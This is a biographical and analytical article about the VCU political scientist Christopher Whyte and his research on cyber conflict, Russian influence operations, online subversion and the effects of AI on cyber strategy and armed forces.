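# Christopher Whyte: career and research on cyber conflict, subversion and artificial intelligence

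## Training, academic posts and field of study

Christopher Whyte is a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), in Richmond, who studies how people and organisations use, misread and adapt to information technology in conflict. Most of his work is on cyber conflict, the struggles that states and other groups carry on through computer networks. He has written about hacking, propaganda, online extremists, armed forces' efforts to absorb artificial intelligence (AI), and what security professionals do in a crisis involving an AI system. He came to these subjects from international relations and economics, not computer science, and his work focuses more on the people who have to make decisions around the technology than on the technology itself.

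### The field and its terms

Political scientists who study cyber conflict examine the motives behind network intrusions more than the engineering. When one government breaks into another's networks, they ask why the intruder chose that target, what it hoped to gain, and why the victim did or didn't retaliate.

The basic unit of study is the cyber operation, an action through computer networks to spy on, disrupt or manipulate a target's systems or information. Examples include copying a foreign ministry's email and scrambling a hospital's records for ransom. An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a population believes or does, often by concealed means. One campaign can contain both, as when hackers steal a political party's email and leak it before an election. The publisher's summary of *Information Warfare in the Age of Cyber Conflict*, a Routledge volume Whyte co-edited,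 makes a similar distinction between cyber warfare, which concerns information only in its digitised form, and information warfare, which concerns information in a much broader sense.

Political warfare means weakening or steering another state's politics without using military force. Examples include secretly funding a friendly party, forging documents and running networks of fake accounts. Subversion means undermining a society's institutions or shared beliefs from within, rather than by open force. The two overlap a good deal, but only political warfare requires the involvement of a foreign state. A home-grown extremist movement can be subversive with no help from abroad.

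Much of Whyte's evidence on decision-making comes from experimental simulations, in which participants work through an invented crisis and the researcher randomly varies one feature between groups. For example, half of a group of officials might read that a criminal gang has attacked a power company, while the other half read that a foreign government did it, with every other detail the same. If the two halves respond differently, the attacker's identity is the likely reason. Real crises do not allow this comparison because they are few, governments keep much of the record secret, and nobody can rerun one with a single fact changed. However, simulations are less realistic because participants know the crisis is invented.

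The Middlebury Institute's *Christopher Whyte*, the fullest of the public profiles, describes his general outlook as "cybernetic", meaning that technology is not neutral and that it and society shape each other. Most social scientists would accept this view. In practice, Whyte seldom studies a technology on its own and looks instead at the circumstances in which decision-makers and the public encounter it. Whyte (2018), in *Dissecting the Digital World*, applied much the same standard in a review of four books on cyber conflict, judging how well they balanced the effects of new digital technology against the political and social setting. He found that all four did this reasonably well, and credited them with taking the study of conflict between states in cyberspace beyond the traditional theories of international relations.

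### From political communication to cyber conflict

Whyte took two bachelor's degrees, in international relations and economics, at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, and then a master's and a doctorate in political science at George Mason University, near Washington. Whyte became interested in cybersecurity during the master's. According to O'Connor (2019), in *Whyte publishes new book on cyberwarfare*, Whyte spent part of the second year in a junior post at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, helping Irving Lachow with research, and realised there how much national security depended on cybersecurity.

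Whyte held other junior policy posts before moving to VCU in 2017. An old VCU Wilder School faculty page lists work at the Cato Institute and the Center for the National Interest, two more Washington think tanks, and a fellowship at George Mason's Center for Security Policy Studies. According to The National Interest's *Christopher Whyte*, he was a program assistant at the Center for the National Interest. That job overlapped with work as an analyst for Wikistrat, a geopolitical consultancy, and with a WSD-Handa fellowship at the Pacific Forum, a research institute then attached to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Applicants for the fellowship are expected to already know something about East Asian security and economics, according to Pacific Forum's *WSD-Handa Fellowship* page, so his interests evidently extended beyond computer networks.

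Whyte completed his doctorate in 2017 with a 426-page dissertation, *Out of the Shadows*, on how subversive groups use information and communications technologies (Whyte, 2017). He sought to explain why some extreme groups use these technologies to disrupt and harass, despite clear incentives not to. Attacking people's websites presumably doesn't help a movement win new supporters. Whyte found that the techniques were mostly low-intensity and that the people using them were mostly at the edges of a movement: hackers, hostile activists and "script kiddies", who run attack tools that others wrote.

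Whyte proposed that when the leaders of a subversive movement make revisionist statements about its aims and methods, hackers at the edge gain a reason to use shady means to rally supporters and disrupt opponents. When leaders stress participation instead, that reason weakens. In the dissertation's abstract, Whyte claims to have demonstrated the pattern but only to have theorised its cause.

This argument is mostly about what leaders say in public and how followers receive it, with only a small part about hacking. Public messages and their reception are central to political communication, the study of how messages pass between politicians, the media and citizens. Whyte had already worked in that field, with a 2016 article on agenda setting in the 2012 US election. Agenda setting is the power to influence which issues people think about, rather than their opinions on those issues. A researcher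 who studies that power in an ordinary campaign can also study how material from an extremist forum or a foreign intelligence service reaches people and what they make of it.

Whyte described his doctoral training similarly in a 2024 interview with the VCU Wilder School, calling it international security "through a lens of political communication". He said it made him a researcher who studies how people encounter information technologies in national security situations. He recalled becoming interested around 2015 and 2016, when foreign adversaries and non-state groups were increasingly using cyber capabilities to create influence as well as to hack. He thinks he was fairly early to the topic. The date of his dissertation partly supports this, since he finished it in 2017 and must have been well into it before Russian interference in the 2016 US election made the topic fashionable.

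Whyte's 2017 dissertation, which later grew into the book *Subversion 2.0*, based its explanation on the statements of leaders. The book instead describes online subversion as "leaderless", an unplanned and uneven feedback between fringe and mainstream.

### Appointments at VCU and elsewhere

VCU hired Whyte for the 2017–18 academic year as an assistant professor in the homeland security and emergency preparedness programme of the L. Douglas Wilder School of Government and Public Affairs, and he has stayed there since. According to Murray-Robertson, in *Wilder School Celebrates Fresh Faces, Promotions*, he was one of four newcomers and had most recently been an adjunct professor at American University in Washington.

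Whyte seems to have been promoted to associate professor in the second half of 2023. VCU Wilder School's *Understanding Cyber Warfare*, an interview dated 1 May 2023, still lists Whyte as an assistant professor. Slipher's *Braving the future of international cybersecurity*, an undated article that discusses the aftermath of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, gives the title as associate professor, as does the 2024 book interview. American universities usually time promotions to the start of the academic year, which would point to August 2023. One version of VCU Wilder School's *Christopher Whyte* profile uses both titles, with "Associate professor" at the top and "assistant professor" in the text. According to the Middlebury Institute, Whyte has tenure, which is in effect a permanent appointment.

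Whyte also holds a secondary appointment as affiliate faculty in the online master's programme in cybersecurity at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in Monterey, California, that belongs to Middlebury College in Vermont. The institute is closing. In August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end all of the institute's in-person programmes and two of its online ones, but the institute assured its online cybersecurity students that the decision did not affect them. The institute reports that in April 2026 the leadership decided to wind down the remaining online master's programmes, including the cybersecurity degree, in August 2027. Whyte's affiliation still stands in late 2026.

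VCU remains Whyte's main employer, but for the 2026–27 academic year Whyte is also a nonresident research fellow of the Institute for Future Conflict at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado. According to Roughton (2024), in *Experts help cadets understand the future of war-fighting*, the institute conducts research and teaching to prepare future officers for conflict in any form. The VCU Wilder School says that fellows join workshops and research with the academy's staff and cadets, and that Whyte's project examines how armed forces turned earlier inventions, such as radar, into lasting capability.

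Outside the university, Whyte runs the Digital Issues Discussion Group and writes regularly for *CSO*, a trade publication for security managers. Slipher picks out two of his columns, one on the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy and one on the Red Cross's proposed rules for civilian hackers in wartime.

### Research areas

The Middlebury profile divides the research into three areas:

- the "socio-cognitive context" of cyber operations, roughly how people's habits of mind and their surroundings affect what they make of an attack
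- coordinated social subversion and political warfare over the internet
- the effect of AI and other emerging technologies on both of these

This scheme has no obvious place for Whyte's book-length work on how armed forces adopt AI. Another short profile, The Cipher Brief's *Christopher Whyte*, fits his publications better. It divides his work into information warfare, decision-making in cyber conflict, and how organisations innovate and adopt technology. He has also kept his older interest in how people get information, as in the 2024 article "Terror Through the Looking Glass", which is about web search engines.

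### Teaching

VCU's programme in homeland security and emergency preparedness was the first of its kind in the United States and grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to VCU News' *How VCU's pioneering homeland security and emergency preparedness program is evolving* (2026), Whyte divides the field's history since then into three periods. Counterterrorism dominated the first. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, brought "a major first correction". The third period, still under way, is a shift from listing threats to studying how systems fail, including which part fails first and what else fails as a result. Whyte gives the example of ransomware in a hospital. Somebody has to repair the servers, but health care, policing and supply chains all depend on networks too, so the people who run them need to know enough to see what the attack could disrupt.

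The course HSEP 400, Crisis Exercise and Simulation, puts this into practice. It arose from a review that found a gap in the curriculum, ran for the first time in spring 2026, and is now a core course with two sections in the autumn. Only eight of the roughly 29 class meetings are lectures. The rest are games, exercises and debriefings, and at the end students design their own simulations. Emergency managers, police forces, intelligence agencies and universities all run exercises, and Whyte refused to build the course around the conventions of any one profession. In the 2023 interview with the VCU Wilder School, he had already described using short games and simulations with undergraduates, and war games lasting several weeks with graduate students.

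In another project that combined teaching with research, Whyte and David Webber, a psychologist in the same programme, had undergraduates work with a computer scientist to read posts from Stormfront and label them by category. VCU News calls Stormfront the largest white supremacist forum online. The students first found that most of the posts are not openly hateful. Members talk about films, the news and hair loss, and their ideology shapes how they talk about them. Students who may later monitor such forums professionally learned that searching only for slurs would miss most of what holds the forum together.

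Whyte also has the impression, from teaching, that students have changed. Students in 2017 had grown up with the financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests, and had not yet seen election interference or ransomware in hospitals. Today's students assume that a cyberattack can disrupt their lives even if it is not aimed at them. Whyte finds them less technically fluent than some of their predecessors, because the tools have become so easy to use that nobody needs to know how they work.

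### Books

Whyte's books, in order of publication, are these:

- 2018: *Understanding Cyber Warfare: Politics, Policy and Strategy* (Routledge), a textbook, with Brian Mazanec
- 2020: *Information Warfare in the Age of Cyber Conflict* (Routledge), a collection of essays, co-edited with Trevor Thrall and Brian Mazanec
- 2022: *Information in War: Military Innovation, Battle Networks, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with Benjamin Jensen and Scott Cuomo (Georgetown University Press)
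- 2023: *Understanding Cyber Warfare*, second edition, again with Mazanec
- 2024: *Subversion 2.0: Leaderlessness, the Internet, and the Fringes of Global Society*, as sole author (Oxford University Press)

Two of Whyte's collaborators have ties to George Mason from around his time there. Thrall supervised his dissertation (the university's record lists the advisor as "Thrall, Aric T"). Mazanec was teaching cyber warfare at George Mason when the textbook came out, and the author notes to the second edition, as reproduced by Abbey's, describe him as a senior executive in the US government. The Wilder School's old faculty page had announced Angelos Stavrou as a third author of the textbook, but the published book names only Whyte and Mazanec.

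The Middlebury Institute and The Cipher Brief both credit Whyte with five books, but the list has only four titles. The fifth is probably the second edition of the textbook, published in 2023, since neither profile names any other title. A World Politics Review profile from before *Information in War* appeared in 2022 credits him with two books and mentions that one as forthcoming. The two must be the textbook and the co-edited volume. *Information in War* and *Subversion 2.0* bring the total to four.

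## Cyber operations as political warfare and online subversion

Whyte rejects the popular picture of cyber conflict as hackers blacking out cities and winning wars. In the 2023 interview with the VCU Wilder School, he described fears of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple a country, as "the stuff of mass hysteria". He said that most online insecurity is crime, and that although the worst incidents are political, most cyber conflict is espionage, subversion, sabotage or information operations. These can add to a state's military potential, but in his view they do not affect the battlefield.

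### The textbook and "cyber doom"

According to O'Connor, the early chapters of Whyte and Mazanec's textbook, *Understanding Cyber Warfare*, begin the history of cyber conflict with the codebreakers of the two world wars and go on to the Pentagon research project that led to the internet. Whyte told her that a new kind of cyber threat has appeared every few years since about 1986. He also said that states now fight each other less in the traditional sense and instead apply a "constant form of low-level pressure".

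The second edition, from 2023, has new data on the growth of national cyber forces over the previous decade. It also covers the early war in Ukraine, the turn to subversive uses of cyberspace after Russia's attack on Crimea in 2014, and emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The new material on proxies best supports Whyte's case. Recent campaigns have relied heavily on criminal gangs and "patriotic" hackers rather than known government agencies, and a government that works through a criminal gang presumably wants to apply pressure it can deny more than it wants to strike a decisive blow.

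The historical record supports Whyte's account of what usually happens. It is weaker evidence about rare events, because a few decades without a catastrophe don't rule out a future one. In 2019 Whyte told O'Connor that a systematic shutdown of a country's cyber capabilities could greatly reduce its power "without a shot being fired", which sounds similar to the scenario he later dismissed. The two statements are compatible if he thinks such a shutdown is possible but very unlikely.

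### Escalation through domestic politics

Many scholars expect low-level cyber pressure to stay low-level, but Whyte (2020), in *Beyond tit-for-tat in cyberspace*, disputes their reasoning. In his account, they analyse escalation, the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope, mainly through the technology and the balance of power between states. On this view, victims often can't be sure who attacked them and a single operation seldom brings much strategic gain, so states respond tit for tat and have little reason to escalate.

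Whyte thinks this account misses political warfare. His alternative runs roughly as follows:

1. States use computer networks to influence each other's politics, as well as to compete for military or economic advantage.
2. These operations do most of their work indirectly. Stealing a party's email barely harms its computers. The harm comes when journalists, voters and politicians react to the contents.
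3. The reactions can change what the victim's government wants to do, or what the public will let it do.
4. A conflict can therefore escalate "laterally", through domestic politics, even if neither side answers a cyberattack with a bigger one.

Russian interference in the 2016 US election, for example, became a bitter issue in American politics but did not lead to ever larger cyberattacks. In 2017 Congress passed new sanctions on Russia despite the president's objections, a response that a scholar who counted only hacks and counter-hacks would miss. In 2018 the US also set out persistent engagement, the policy of continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to respond to attacks.

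Defenders of the older view can reasonably reply that sanctions and a new cyber policy are still far from war. In a paper arguing for restraint in cyberspace, the Cato Institute cites US operations against North Korea's weapons programme, which demonstrated American capability while avoiding escalation. The Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy likewise treated cyber operations as a means of controlling escalation. Defenders can add that governments face domestic pressure after any provocation, including a border incident or a spy scandal, so the lateral route may have little to do with cyber operations in particular.

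This disagreement is partly about what should count as escalation and partly about causes, which are hard to establish because many things influence a government's policy in the months after a hack. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, suggest asking how cyber capabilities escalate conflicts under particular geopolitical conditions, rather than whether they do. Their mechanisms include "pressure release" and "spark". This seems a better way to frame the problem, since the same operation might let two rivals vent their anger in a calm year but start a conflict during a crisis. Whyte's argument would then describe one route among several.

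### What hacking adds to an influence operation

Whyte, Trevor Thrall and Mazanec edited *Information Warfare in the Age of Cyber Conflict* partly to correct what they saw as an excessive interest in hacking. In their introduction to the Routledge volume, they define information warfare as one party's deliberate use or manipulation of information to sway an adversary's decisions for military or strategic gain. Western governments, they write, long saw it mainly as interference with military command, such as breaking into the networks that carry orders. Authoritarian governments took a broader view. China built a sophisticated censorship system after facing online dissent in the 1990s, because its leaders saw that the internet changed the content of politics as well as how it was conducted.

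The editors call the usual focus on the cyber element of these campaigns "fundamentally misleading". In a chapter of the same book, *Cyber conflict at the intersection of information operations*, Maness, Jensen and colleagues (2020) partly support this view. They say that information operations aided by hacking are surely a minority, since anyone can run an influence campaign with very simple tools, but that this minority may have the greatest impact.

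To explain what such campaigns damage, Whyte (2020), in *Protectors without Prerogative*, describes democracies as information systems. Public debate doesn't necessarily lead people to the truth, he says, but under normal conditions it moderates their views, because leaders, experts, legislators and an independent press all handle the same information and check each other. He thinks this depends on four things:

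- **Quality:** accurate and extensive information has to reach the public.
- **Origin:** a citizen who makes a reasonable effort should be able to find out who is behind a message.
- **Credibility:** people have to believe that the debate is real and that nobody is secretly staging it.
- **Freedom:** people have to trust that they can express almost any view, with exceptions only at the extreme fringes.

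The system can fail without foreign interference. Whyte's example is the debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration inflated the threat of Iraqi weapons and legislators were unwilling to challenge it so soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A foreign campaign deliberately targets the same weaknesses. A fake American activist on Facebook conceals the origin of a message, and people who know that such accounts exist may start to doubt real activists too.

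Hackers can supply stolen documents, and click fraud can make a false story look popular by generating fake clicks. But in this account, Whyte treats the insecurity of computer networks as secondary to the way social media let anyone publish without going through an editor. In another article on the same question, "Cyber conflict or democracy 'hacked'?", he argues that technology companies make the problem worse because they don't see themselves as working parts of a democracy. He borrows a model from computer science, the Byzantine failure, in which some parts of a system pass on false or conflicting messages and the rest have to reach agreement anyway. A search company that removes disruptive content may still leave that weakness in place.

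This is a problem for armed forces because most democracies restrict what their militaries may do at home. Whyte recommends that militaries get better at using social conditions, such as a bitter domestic dispute, to predict attacks, and that they use those predictions when trying to shape an adversary's behaviour in cyberspace.

By 2024 he was giving hacking a bigger part. In CSO's *Russia’s use of malware to enhance election influence operations* (2024), a column dated 28 February, he sorts the combinations of hacking and influence into four types:

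| Type | How it works |
|---|---|
| Preparatory | Hackers scout targets, take over accounts or build networks of infected computers before a campaign |
| Manipulative | The attack is itself meant to influence people, as when hackers compromise a voting system |
| Parallel | Hacking and propaganda hit the same country at the same time, without clear coordination |
| Influence-enabling | Propaganda increases the social and political impact of a hack |

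Researchers have concentrated on manipulative and parallel attacks, which are easier to see. Whyte thinks these often help an influence campaign less than people suppose, and that preparatory work deserves more attention. Iasiello is more sceptical. In *What is the Role of Cyber Operations in Information Warfare?*, he argues that cyber operations at best support information campaigns, and that even espionage played only a minor part in the US elections of 2016 and 2020. This is close to Whyte's position in 2020, before a study of Russian advertising changed his emphasis.

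### The Russian Facebook advertisements

"From Russia with fear", a 2023 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* by Whyte, Ugochukwu Etudo, Victoria Yoon and Niam Yaraghi, examines what drove the Internet Research Agency's choice of targets and topics. The agency (IRA), an organisation in St Petersburg, ran fake American accounts and bought Facebook ads before and after the 2016 election.

Whyte's three co-authors, Etudo, Yoon and Yaraghi, then worked in business schools at the University of Connecticut and VCU. Their earlier paper, *From Facebook to the Streets* (2019), used the 3,393 ads that Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee released in May 2018. The committee had published the ads as scanned images, and text-recognition software could read only 2,471 of them, or about 73%. The researchers used a program to sort the ads into ten topics according to which words tended to appear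 together, then compared the topics with a crowd-sourced list of 1,921 Black Lives Matter protests between August 2014 and May 2018.

Their statistical model, a Poisson regression, is a standard method for counts. In simplified form it is:

log(expected protests) = β₀ + β₁ × impressions + the sum of (βⱼ × score for topic j)

Impressions are the number of times users saw the ads, and each β measures how strongly one factor is associated with the number of protests. The researchers ran the model for protests on the same day as an ad and for periods of one and ten days before and after it. Ads about police brutality were associated with more protests in every version. The association was strongest on the same day, with a coefficient of 1.347, meaning that a one-unit rise in the topic's score was associated with about 3.8 times as many protests. Ads for self-defence classes tended to appear when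 there were fewer protests.

These results are less precise than they look. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their expected value, and these counts varied far more. With 797 daily observations, a well-fitting model would have a chi-squared statistic near 800, but the reported values run from 3,960 to 16,700. Unless the researchers corrected for this, they overstated the statistical significance of their results. The police brutality result may well remain significant after a correction, since it appears in every version, but some of the weaker ones might not. Etudo and colleagues say their work supports no causal conclusions. They think the Russians were probably watching the news and seizing opportunities rather than causing protests.

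In the 2023 article, Whyte and his colleagues examined the order in which the ads appeared. He recounts in the CSO column that the IRA first published frightening material, then replaced it with messages urging people to act, both for audiences sympathetic to Black Lives Matter and for supporters of the police. The cycle began again after an incident of police violence or a rally against it. Whyte argues that foreigners pretending to be locals can't easily create a sensation out of nothing without exposing themselves, so they have to wait for a domestic event and build on it.

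The team also unexpectedly found that the IRA had used click-fraud malware, including a program called FaceMusic, against Facebook users. Whyte believes the IRA infected an initial group of gullible people and used their accounts to make its content more visible to everyone else. He calls the whole sequence a "capture chain", a play on "kill chain", the security industry's term for the steps of an attack. The operators first establish a presence on social media, then use a domestic event to win an audience, and then use malware to reach a wider one.

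The evidence for the timing is stronger than the evidence for the malware's importance. Whyte calls malware "the key", but finding it in a campaign doesn't show how much extra reach it provided, let alone whether anyone changed their mind. His own column gives another reason for doubt, since he notes that hackers backed by Russia and Iran have regularly combined malware with influence operations since 2020, "to questionable results".

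Vargo and Hopp, at the University of Colorado Boulder, found that the IRA spent about $75,000 on the ads, which drew some 40.5 million impressions and about 3.7 million clicks. That is a click rate of 9.2%, compared with 0.9% to 1.8% for a typical digital ad. The ads that evoked fear and anger did best. The University of Florida (2023) reported that its own researchers analyzed thousands of the ads and found nearly the reverse. The most engaging ones were full of positive feelings and encouraged people to feel good about their own group. The two teams may have measured engagement differently. If malware produced some of the clicks, a possibility Whyte's finding raises, the click rate also overstates how much real people liked the ads.

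A click does not show that someone's vote changed. The best evidence on attitudes comes from Twitter. "Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter" surveyed the same people repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to what had appeared in their Twitter timelines. 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and people saw far more from ordinary news media and US politicians. The study concluded that the campaign was unlikely to have had more than a relatively minor influence on individual attitudes and voting. Facebook could have been different, and a campaign can affect politics without changing votes, for example by making people suspicious of each other. But "From Russia with fear" describes what the IRA's operators did and does not show that their method worked.

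The emphasis on fear still describes Russian practice well. North and Shushkevich (2026) write in *Inside Russia’s Psychological War on European Democracy* that Russian operations in Europe now rarely try to convince voters of specific falsehoods and instead try to change which anxieties matter most to them.

### Leaderlessness

Much online subversion has no foreign agency behind it. In *Subversion 2.0*, Whyte (2024) asks why fringe ideas and people became so visible in mainstream politics in the early 21st century. This needs explaining because extreme movements are usually fragmented, quarrelsome and unpopular. The ease of spreading information online explains little, because everyone benefits from it.

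His answer is "leaderlessness", a loop with four stages. In the 2024 interview with the VCU Wilder School, he describes it in this order:

1. Closed, conspiratorial online communities take an extreme story and simplify, standardise and amplify it.
2. Social media and other sites built on users' own posts carry the story quickly into mainstream settings.
3. Politicians and celebrities start to interpret events through it and repeat parts of it in public.
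4. The fringe communities take up those public statements, read their own meaning into them and use them to extend the story.

The name plays on "leaderless resistance", an older strategy that white supremacists and other subversive movements have used. As Whyte describes it, such a movement deliberately separates its public face from its extreme core. Parties and commentators present a palatable version of the cause, while more extreme members say and do things that the public face can then deny. (The term more often means small cells or individuals acting without orders.) Leaderlessness involves much the same split, but nobody has to plan it. A politician can repeat a fringe idea without knowing where it came from, and the forum users who started it may have had no political strategy.

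Whyte also claims that mainstream ideas influence the fringe much less in this loop than fringe ideas influence the mainstream, because the people who run fringe platforms and forums control what information circulates there. Famous people can supply the fringe with material but have little control over how the fringe uses it.

His main example is 6 January 2021, when a crowd attacked the US Capitol as Congress met to certify the presidential election. Certification is normally a formality that few voters notice. In Whyte's account, fringe communities made it enormously important to scattered groups across the electorate, which helped create the conditions for the attack. The loop fits the events fairly well. Online communities had built up stories of a stolen election, prominent politicians repeated versions of them, and supporters then took those statements as confirmation and a reason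 to come to Washington. The groups didn't need a central command because they shared a date and an understanding of what it meant.

The example is less helpful for the claim about direction. For months before the vote, President Donald Trump had been saying on television and to tens of millions of followers that postal ballots would lead to fraud. One could reasonably conclude that the story spread mainly from the top down and that the forums elaborated on it. Whyte's loop includes public figures' statements, so it is consistent with this reading, but it allows for influence in both directions and doesn't show which is stronger.

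The idea that leaders can't control the fringe has better support, at least on vaccination. When Trump, the most influential person in the movement, recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his own supporters booed him.

A proper test would track specific phrases and claims over time and record whether they appeared first on fringe sites or among politicians and the mainstream press. It would also have to include fringe ideas that failed to spread. There must be many of these, and a study that looks only at successes, such as the stolen-election story, will make the fringe seem more powerful than it is.

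Whyte thinks the internet has helped subversive movements more than it has helped conventional activists or terrorists. He attributes this to how the internet changed society rather than to anything intrinsic to the technology. Earlier information revolutions, such as the printing press and the telegraph, also brought upheaval before institutions adapted. He is fairly hopeful because people made these systems and can regulate and redesign them.

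### Advice to practitioners

Whyte covers much of this for security managers in his *CSO* columns. The usual advice on election interference is that companies are at risk if they help to run elections or stand for a contested social or political issue. His study of the Russian ads led him to add that the risk lies more with a company's workforce than with the company itself, because the IRA used malware to target individuals on social media. He recommends training staff, limiting the use of personal devices and adding political intelligence to security analysis. He also wants companies to consider when employees' backgrounds and habits create new risks. This could easily turn into monitoring employees' politics, a danger he doesn't discuss in the column.

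In the column on the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy, which Slipher quotes, Whyte welcomes the department's decision to drop the idea of a cyber Pearl Harbor. Most potential targets in the US are privately owned, and the Pentagon can't shield them all from cyberattacks. He is more pessimistic about the Red Cross's rules for civilian hackers in wartime. Some hacker groups had accepted them, to many people's surprise, but the surge of hacking after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 made him doubt that such norms could hold.

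*Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs*, a 2025 commentary in The Cipher Brief whose attribution to Whyte is uncertain, applies similar thinking to organised crime. It compares two Russian-linked gangs that collapsed after someone leaked their internal messages. Conti declared "full support" for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and an angry insider published more than 60,000 of its messages. Some victims then stopped paying ransoms for fear of breaking sanctions, and by May the gang had abandoned its name. In February 2025, a leaker released nearly 200,000 of Black Basta's messages and accused the gang of hacking Russian banks.

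The commentary recommends doing this deliberately, by encouraging leaks, rewarding informers and spreading doubts about gang leaders on underground forums, which in effect means using subversion against criminals. Black Basta's own origins show the plan's weakness. The gang was largely a product of Conti's collapse, and appeared within weeks of it with some of the same people. Leaks can destroy a gang's name and its members' trust in each other, but while Russia shelters those members, they can start again under another name.

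## How AI enters cyber operations and armed forces

In 2019 Whyte, Benjamin Jensen and Scott Cuomo published "Algorithms at War", on the promise and limits of military AI, in *International Studies Review*. Whyte has since written his own articles on AI in cyber conflict, where attacks and defences may adapt faster than people can follow. He has also continued to work with Jensen and Cuomo on AI in armed forces, which often adapt slowly or not at all.

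### What machine learning changes

Whyte (2020) argued in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects* that AI would unsettle American cyber strategy, mostly by making rivals harder to interpret. The article appeared in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal, and grew out of a conference paper, *Problems of Poison* (2020). He warned against treating AI as a single technology, a concern he returned to in his later idea of "Great Machine" thinking. He thought machine learning mattered most for cyber conflict. A machine-learning program works out its own rules from data and a desired result, instead of following rules that a person wrote.

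Strategists had built their policies around human hackers, and Whyte thought machine learning weakened several of their assumptions:

- **Skill is scarce.** A sophisticated campaign used to need sophisticated people. Software that chooses and adjusts its own methods takes over some of that skill, so weaker groups can do more.
- **Old threats stay solved.** Adaptive software can look for indirect routes to a target, so incidents may recur where defenders thought they had dealt with the problem.
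- **An intruder is either spying or attacking.** Defenders already struggle to tell which. An intruder may now be trying to interfere with the victim's AI, which can look even less aggressive than spying.
- **Cyber operations mostly affect cyberspace.** Once armed forces use networked AI for intelligence analysis or planning, an intruder can influence those as well.

He had little direct evidence for this in 2020, so the article is mainly a forecast. His main example was Trickbot, malware that seemed to choose its victims intelligently, but he acknowledged that people had programmed that behaviour by hand.

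Whyte expected AI to give attackers an advantage only against very valuable targets, and thought it would otherwise help defenders about as much as attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) supports this caution. It reviews nine existing arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and finds cyber conflict too varied for a single answer.

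### AI systems as targets

Whyte distinguishes two ways to subvert an AI system. An input attack deceives a working system by manipulating what it observes, without changing its code. A poisoning attack corrupts the data from which the system learns, so that it learns an inaccurate model of the world.

Neither has to involve hacking. An army could put decoy vehicles among its real ones during exercises, for example, so that NATO's analytical software learns from false data about the army's normal size. Whyte concedes that this is ordinary military deception and that the weakness isn't peculiar to cyber conflict. But AI systems depend on computer networks for their data and operation, which gives governments a new reason to break into those networks. An intruder who can distort a rival's threat assessments might influence where the rival sends troops or spends money.

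Defenders can certify where their data came from, or train a system on separate portions of the data to see whether one portion skews the results. Whyte doubted they would do this consistently, because computer systems vary widely and companies have commercial reasons to release products quickly.

### Persistent engagement and the "flash crash"

Most of the article's policy argument concerns persistent engagement, the 2018 US policy. Richard Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller developed its logic while attached to US Cyber Command. They argued that threats of punishment work badly online because it is hard to convey what a retaliation means, and the means to retaliate are often not ready in time. In their view, American forces should instead operate continuously in foreign networks and make hostile operations harder to carry out, an effect they call "friction". In theory, rivals gradually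 learn which behaviour the United States will tolerate, and both sides settle into "agreed competition".

Whyte thinks AI complicates persistent engagement in several ways. Friction only works if it burdens the rival, and AI may make it easy to rebuild whatever the Americans disrupt. The policy also treats espionage as acceptable, but an operation to poison an AI system may look just like espionage until it takes effect. The United States would have to explain the difference to its rivals, but under persistent engagement it can communicate only through its operations. Success would also be harder to measure, because a fall in familiar attacks might only mean that rivals had switched to other methods.

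His most original objection is what he calls the "learning problem". Every American operation gives rivals data about how the Americans behave, and a rival with good AI can use that data to improve. It might even provoke minor clashes to train its own systems or to teach American systems a misleading pattern. A defender of the policy could answer that rivals are supposed to learn from it. Whyte's reply, in effect, is that they will instead learn how to carry on while avoiding the consequences. Which lesson they learn probably depends on how much the operations hurt them, so the learning problem is most serious where friction is already weak.

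The article also raises the possibility of an AI-driven "flash crash". On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points in 36 minutes and recovered much of the loss within hours. The usual explanation is that automated trading programs reacted to an unusual sale and then to each other. In a cyber version, one country's defensive system might misclassify a probe as an attack and respond. The other country's system would respond in turn, and the exchange could grow before anyone understood it. Whyte thought this could shut down critical infrastructure or lead to a counterattack large enough to provoke a response outside cyberspace.

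He did not estimate how likely this was. Existing automated attacks tend to stop because their programmers include kill switches, and the same could be true of AI. But no authority can stop rival governments' systems the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. Whyte advised planners not to write persistent engagement into fixed procedures or computer code. He also wanted officials from other parts of national defence to help supervise these systems, since the damage might appear in those areas first.

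### Early expectations and later events

Whyte was more restrained in a 2021 *A scientist's opinion* interview with the European Parliament's Science Media Hub. He said it was premature to claim that cybersecurity practice was already transforming entirely. He expected it to evolve as AI became cheaper and more people learned to use it. Speed was "probably the biggest game changer", he said, and he compared some of the changes to moving from hot air balloons to jet planes. He expected criminals and governments to exploit stolen information sooner, and what either side knew about the other to go out of date faster. Defenders would also benefit, for instance from AI that repairs software.

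His 2024 article in *The Cyber Defense Review*, "Beyond 'Bigger, Faster, Smarter, Better'", assesses how people think about AI and cyber conflict. The title is a criticism of the usual shorthand for what AI does. He had used part of that shorthand himself in 2021, when he said that cyber engagements would get "smarter and faster at the same time".

Sources from 2026 support the emphasis on speed. Campus Technology's *Research Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found AI increasing the speed and scale of cyber activity without replacing the methods defenders already face. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), a US Army Cyber Command account of AI in defensive operations, calls speed the command's "primary weapon".

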